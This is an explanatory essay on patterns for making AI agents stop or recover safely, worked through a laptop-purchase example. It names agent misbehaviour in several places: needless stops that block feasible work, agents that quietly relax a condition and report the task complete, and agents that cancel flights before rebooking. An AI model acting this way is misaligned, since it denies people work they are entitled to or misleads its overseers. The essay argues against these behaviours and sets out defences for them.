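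Checking first delays every task, including the many with nothing wrong. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, part of the documentation for its agent-building toolkit, describes how developers can run a check on the user's request before the main agent starts or alongside it. Running it alongside is faster, but the agent may do work that has to be thrown away. OpenAI also recommends putting checks next to the tool that takes the action, because a check on the user's request runs only for the first agent in a chain. If that agent hands the order to a purchasing agent, a check on the manager's original message won't catch a basket worth 40,500 euros.

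### Finding a minimal conflict

If a system tells the manager only that her request is impossible, she has to work out which of her conditions clash. A constraint solver, a program that searches for a solution satisfying a list of conditions, can find a minimal conflicting set, which is a group of conditions that can't all be met together, although the rest can be if she drops any one.

The simplest method leaves out one condition at a time and checks whether the rest have a solution. If they do, the omitted condition goes back in. If they still conflict, it stays out because it isn't needed to explain the conflict.

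| Condition left out | Conditions still in force | Solution? | What the solver does |
|---|---|---|---|
| English keyboards | 40 laptops, 40,000 euros, Friday, invoice | No | Leaves it out |
| Payment by invoice | 40 laptops, 40,000 euros, Friday | No | Leaves it out |
| 40 laptops | 40,000 euros, Friday | Yes, with 39 laptops | Puts it back |
| 40,000 euros | 40 laptops, Friday | Yes, for 40,500 euros | Puts it back |
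| Friday | 40 laptops, 40,000 euros | Yes, for 38,000 euros | Puts it back |

The number of laptops, the budget and the deadline therefore conflict. This method needs one check per condition. Faster methods remove conditions in groups, which helps when there are hundreds of conditions and only a few matter.

The solver can also find the manager's options by relaxing one of the three conditions at a time, as little as possible, while keeping the other two. The express fee leaves 37,500 euros, enough for 39 laptops by Friday, at a total of 39,550 euros including the fee. Getting all 40 by Friday takes 500 euros more than the budget, and getting all 40 within the budget means waiting until Wednesday. Splitting the order doesn't help, because sending 39 laptops by express and one by free delivery also costs 40,500 euros.

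A request can contain several minimal conflicts, and the solver may not find the smallest one first. Suppose English keyboards are out of stock until Monday. The keyboard requirement then conflicts with the deadline on its own, but the steps in the table would still return the conflict over number, budget and deadline. The manager might approve another 500 euros, and the agent would then stop again because of the keyboards.

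One of Shore's readers made a similar complaint about failing fast. Someone who had left out several settings would fix one, restart the program and run into the next. Shore (2005) replied in *Fail Fast and User Interaction* that, for files users edit, he would add a scanner that reports all the problems at once. The agent can similarly test each choice against all the conditions before offering it. With the keyboards out of stock, only the later date would pass.

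The method takes the price, stock and delivery dates as given. If the agent has misread the delivery page, the solver will return a precise explanation of a conflict that doesn't exist.

### What a stop report should contain

The agent's report to the manager could read as follows.

> Stopped before ordering. 40 laptops cost 38,000 euros. Express delivery, the only option that arrives by Friday, adds 2,500. The total of 40,500 is 500 over your limit.
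>
> These three conditions conflict: 40 laptops, delivery by Friday, no more than 40,000 euros. English keyboards and payment by invoice are not a problem.
>
> No money spent. The basket at the supplier is now empty again, and the rental of the current laptops continues unchanged.
>
> Your choices:
>
> 1. 39 laptops by Friday for 39,550 euros
> 2. 40 laptops next Wednesday for 38,000 euros
> 3. 40 laptops by Friday for 40,500 euros, if you approve another 500

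The manager can reply with a single number. The agent can't choose for her because it has no information on whether one employee could manage without a laptop or who would have to approve the extra money.

Shore gives similar advice about error messages for programmers. A message that reports an empty result only repeats the failed check, and one that reports only that a setting is missing gives too little context. The message should name the setting and the file. "Order failed: budget exceeded" has the same problem, because the manager would have to look up the price and the delivery options again.

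The third paragraph of the report matters most when an agent stops partway through. Without it, she would have to check with the supplier and the rental company before doing anything else.

Her answer may also arrive hours later. LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building agents, saves the agent's progress and waits indefinitely for a reply. LangChain advises that after a long wait, the agent should look up prices, stock and policies again before acting, since they may have changed. If the express fee has gone up by 100 euros in the meantime, the 500 euros the manager approved is no longer enough.

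### Putting risky steps last

The sequence of steps determines how much there is to undo if one fails. As a made-up example, suppose the laptop order has a 20% chance of failing and ending the rental has a 1% chance. Cancelling a laptop order takes someone 20 minutes, but getting the rented laptops back takes 300 minutes. If the agent ends the rental first, the expected time spent undoing it is 0.99 × 0.20 × 300, or about 59 minutes. If it orders the laptops first, the expected time is 0.80 × 0.01 × 20, or about 10 seconds. The agents that cancelled a flight before looking for a replacement seat took the steps in the wrong sequence.

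Sometimes the risky step has to come first, for instance if the rental company must collect the old laptops before there is room for the new ones. In that case, the agent should get approval before taking that step.

When a person answers an agent's question in LangGraph, the framework restarts the step that contained the question from its beginning. If the agent placed an order earlier in that step, it will place the order again. LangChain therefore recommends putting actions with outside effects after the question, or making them idempotent, so that repeating them changes nothing further. For example, an agent buying 40 laptops can set the quantity in the basket to 40 rather than add 40, because adding them twice would leave 80.

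### Reserving and rehearsing

When a task depends on several parties, the agent can ask each one to hold something before it commits to any of them. Databases do this with two-phase commit. In the first phase, a coordinator asks every participant to prepare the change and promise to carry it out if told to. In the second, it tells them all to go ahead if everyone promised, or to release what they were holding if anyone refused. The agent could ask the supplier to hold 40 laptops, the courier to hold a delivery slot and the accounts department to set aside the money. The conflict would appear when the accounts department refused 40,500 euros, and the agent would then release the laptops and the delivery slot.

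Holding the laptops while the manager decides prevents half-finished purchases, but nobody else can buy them during the hold. If the agent crashes, the supplier may not know whether to keep waiting. With an expiry time, the supplier knows when to release the laptops, but the hold may run out before the manager has decided.

A dry run burdens the other parties less. The agent completes every step except the last and checks the result, for example by reading the checkout page for a laptop order without clicking "buy". This is especially useful for bulk changes, where a person can review a list of 2,000 files before the agent deletes them. A dry run doesn't guarantee that the final action will succeed, since somebody else may buy the last laptops a minute later.

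### Limits on time, money and retries

Limits stop runs that fail in ways nobody thought to check for. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on the same software as Claude Code, sets no limit on a run by default. Developers can cap the amount spent on the model or the number of turns, each of which is one round of model output and tool use. OpenAI's *Running agents* gives a default limit of 10 turns for the company's toolkit, after which the run ends with an error.

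A run can exceed its spending cap because the cost of a response is known only after it arrives. Anthropic warns that the excess can be as much as the cost of that response, plus whatever any helper agents spend before they stop. If a run has spent $4.90 of a $5 cap, a 60-cent response brings the total to $5.50.

The cap also covers only the cost of running the model. An agent with a $5 cap could still order laptops for 40,500 euros. Lin and colleagues call the budget for running the model internal and the budget for purchases external, and each needs its own limit. The purchase limit belongs in the payment tool, which should keep a running total. If the tool only checked each order against a 40,000-euro limit, the agent could place two orders of 20 laptops each with express delivery. Each order would pass at 21,500 euros, but the total would be 43,000.

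An abrupt limit can also prevent the agent from writing the stop report. A run that reaches Anthropic's turn limit ends with an error code and no final response. If the agent has just ordered the laptops and hasn't yet arranged delivery, nobody gets an explanation. A designer can set a lower limit, after which the agent must start no new work and use its remaining turns to undo steps and write the report.

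Agents often notice too late that they are running out of budget, so a simple projection may help. If a job has 12 similar steps and the first 4 have used half the budget, the whole job will need about one and a half times the budget. Lin and colleagues compared such projections with agents' own estimates in a simulated warehouse. The agents were usually better at predicting how much storage space they would need, but the projection was often about as good at predicting how much money they would need. The projection works only if the number of steps is known, as it was in the warehouse.

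Retries need a limit too. By default, LangChain's retry tool tries a failed call twice more, after waits of about one and two seconds, varied randomly so that many agents don't all retry at once. Retries multiply if several layers of software retry independently, so three layers that each try three times will make 27 attempts at the same call. The Cooperative Computing Lab's *Fail Fast, Fail Often* therefore argues against low-level software that spends an hour quietly retrying a failed transfer. Each layer should report its failures in a consistent way so that the software above it can decide what to do.

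### Circuit breakers

Immediate retries help only if the fault passes quickly, but problems with a remote service can last minutes or hours. Each attempt also keeps the user waiting and adds load to a service that may already be overloaded. Nygard's remedy is the circuit breaker, a piece of software between a program and the service it calls.

A circuit breaker has three states. While it is closed, calls go through to the service and the breaker counts failures. After too many failures, it opens, and every call fails immediately without reaching the service. After a cooling-off period, it becomes half-open and lets one call through as a test. If that call succeeds, the breaker closes. Otherwise, it opens again for another cooling-off period.

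Suppose the supplier's website stops responding for 20 minutes, and each call takes 30 seconds to time out. An agent that keeps trying makes 40 failed calls. An agent with a breaker that opens after five failures and waits five minutes between tests makes only eight. But its first successful test comes 24 minutes after the fault began, four minutes after the website recovered. A shorter wait between tests would reduce this delay but send more calls to a failing service.

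In *Circuit Breaker*, Fowler (2014) suggests refinements such as opening the breaker when half of all calls fail, or setting different thresholds for different faults. He adds that some errors are part of normal business and shouldn't count as failures. For example, if the supplier's website replies that a laptop is out of stock, the website is working. Staff should be able to open or reset the breaker by hand, and the breaker should log every change of state, because repeated opening is often the first sign of a deeper problem.

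The same idea can apply to an agent's behavior. Claude Code's limit on blocked actions, for example, counts refusals instead of failed calls.

### Undoing completed steps

Within one database, software can group several changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. If the third of four changes fails, the database discards the first two. But a transaction that takes hours can hold up shorter ones that need the same data. In 1987, the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long transaction into a saga, a series of short ones that each take effect immediately.

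Every step in a saga has a compensating step that reverses its effect. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating steps for everything already completed, normally in reverse order. Sookocheff applies the idea to a trip booked through separate services, which an ordinary transaction can't cover because no single database covers them all.

In the laptop purchase, the agent first sets aside the money, then orders the laptops, books the courier and ends the rental. If the courier cancels before the rental ends, the agent cancels the laptop order and releases the money.

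A compensating step can't always restore the original situation. The supplier may charge a cancellation fee, and other people can act on the intermediate steps before they are reversed. While the 40,000 euros was set aside, the accounts department might have turned down another team's purchase, and releasing the money doesn't reverse that decision. Compensating steps can also fail. If the supplier's website is down when the agent tries to cancel, the agent has to queue the cancellation and retry it later, and it should note in its stop report that the order is still open.

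### Falling back to a safe state

If the agent can't finish and can't undo everything, it should at least leave things in a state that does no further harm. In the laptop example, it should let the rental continue and pay for nothing else. The company pays another week's rent, but everyone has a computer.

Whether stopping is safe depends on the task. It wasn't safe when cars stopped on a busy street, or when prescriptions for drugs that patients needed were blocked. For sensitive security work, OpenAI recommends refusing an action if the person or program reviewing it doesn't respond in time. That would also suit the laptop purchase, but not a task that keeps something running, such as renewing a server contract an hour before it expires.

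A fallback can also keep part of the service running. Fowler's examples are queuing a card payment for later and showing slightly old data when new data isn't available. Old data would be a poor fallback for the laptop order, because a small price change could determine whether a choice fits the budget. Shore suggests that a program working through a batch of jobs should alert an administrator when one fails and continue with the next. If the manager had also asked for 10 desks, the agent could still order those, provided they didn't share the laptop budget.

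### When stopping is the wrong decision

Some stops are unnecessary. The manager might have been happy to spend another 500 euros and be annoyed that the agent asked. She can avoid this by allowing the agent in advance to go slightly over budget, say by 2%, to 40,800 euros. She would then have to accept that the agent may go over budget when it doesn't need to.

Needless stops are a bigger problem when the check relies on judgment. If most purchases are feasible, even a model that seldom makes mistakes can stop more feasible purchases than infeasible ones. Comparing two figures, such as 40,500 and 40,000, gives the wrong result only if the figures are wrong. A designer can therefore let simple calculations stop the agent outright and have the agent ask a question when the check requires judgment.

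LangChain offers an experimental tool that blocks an action if a model estimates at least a 50% chance that it is risky or unauthorized. By Horvitz's rule, that threshold is right if a mistaken block does as much harm as a mistaken approval. If a bad purchase wastes 120 minutes and a needless block wastes 27, the threshold should be about 18%.

Stopping can also throw away useful work. An agent asked to research 40 suppliers should hand over the 30 it finished before its budget ran out. It should save each result as it goes, since a run that reaches a limit may end without a final answer. Buying 39 of 40 laptops is different, because it rules out other choices and leaves only 450 euros of the budget, not enough for the last laptop. An agent can safely hand over partial work if the person can still choose any of the other options.

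Other obstacles go away on their own. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* recommends retrying after brief faults, such as a slow connection, and distinguishes these from faults that take longer to fix. An agent can't always tell which kind it faces, but it can work out how long it can wait. If the supplier accepts express orders until 3 p.m. on Wednesday and the manager usually replies within three hours, the agent can keep looking for a lower price until noon. After that, waiting may leave her with only one of her three choices.

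The hardest problem is an agent that avoids stopping by quietly relaxing a condition. It might order 39 laptops and report the purchase complete, or decide that "by Friday" means dispatched by Friday. Like the default setting in Shore's example, this hides the problem until somebody notices the consequences. Stricter instructions to finish the task could make this behavior more common.

The best protection is to store the conditions outside the model and have ordinary code compare them with the order just before payment. Anthropic's toolkit lets developers add a hook, a function that runs before a tool does and can reject the call. The agent then receives the rejection and has to change the order or report the conflict. Only the manager should be able to change the stored conditions. Code can check a number, a total or a delivery date, but a person still has to review conditions such as whether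 a laptop is "suitable for the design team".

### Choosing patterns and measuring the results

The patterns work best in combination, and the table shows where each is most useful.

| Pattern | Kind of task it suits | Use in the laptop purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Checking conditions first | The agent can look up the relevant facts before acting | Add up price and delivery for 40 laptops |
| Reversible steps first | Replacing something people still need | End the rental last |
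| Reservation | Several parties must all agree, or stock is scarce | Hold the laptops and the courier |
| Dry run | Bulk changes and purchases with a preview | Read the total at checkout |
| Limits | Open-ended work, such as research or debugging | Cap both the search and the purchase |
| Circuit breaker | Many calls to the same outside service | Pause when the supplier's website fails |
| Transaction | Several changes in one database | Update the company's equipment list |
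| Compensating steps | Long processes that involve several organizations | Cancel the order if delivery falls through |
| Safe state | Work that may stop partway through | Keep the rented laptops |

To find out whether these patterns work, a company needs to log four things. The first is false stops, as a share of feasible tasks. Someone has to recheck a sample of stopped tasks to see which could have been completed. If the manager approves another 500 euros and the purchase goes through, the stop wasn't false, because the task was infeasible within the original limit. If she has to approve more money every week, though, she is probably setting her limits too low.

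The second is the rate of false continuations, meaning the share of infeasible tasks in which the agent carried on when it should have stopped. To find them, the reviewer has to compare the finished work with the original request, because the agent may have relaxed a requirement and then described only the relaxed version in its summary.

Time to stop should run from when the agent had the information it needed to stop until it aborted. If the agent sees the express fee after 3 minutes and stops after 25, its time to stop is 22 minutes. Counting from the start of the task would unfairly penalize agents whose obstacles appear late. The log should also show any irreversible actions the agent took between getting the information and aborting.

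The codes that agent software records aren't enough to calculate these rates. Anthropic's codes show whether a run reached a turn limit, exceeded a budget or crashed. But an agent that correctly explains why it can't buy the laptops has finished normally, so the software would probably record a success. LangChain warns that model providers also report refusals as successful responses. The company therefore needs its own field to record whether the agent completed the task, stopped or asked for help, and why.

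Planted tasks can provide cases with known answers. Nygard recommends testing software against a deliberately faulty substitute for the real service, for example one that accepts a connection and then sends one byte per second. A company could similarly give its agent two versions of the laptop order, one with an express fee of 2,500 euros and the other with a fee of 1,900, which brings the total to 39,900. An agent that stops on both is too cautious, and one that places both orders isn't checking the total.

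The last measure is human minutes per completed task, which can make the worse system look better if it leaves out the time people spend on tasks the system didn't complete. Suppose one agent completes 80 of 100 tasks and takes 400 minutes of people's time, while another completes 90 and takes 540. The first looks better, at 5 minutes per completed task compared with 6. But if people need 30 minutes to do each remaining task by hand, the totals are 1,000 minutes with the first agent and 840 with the second, or 10 and 8.4 minutes for each of the 100 tasks.
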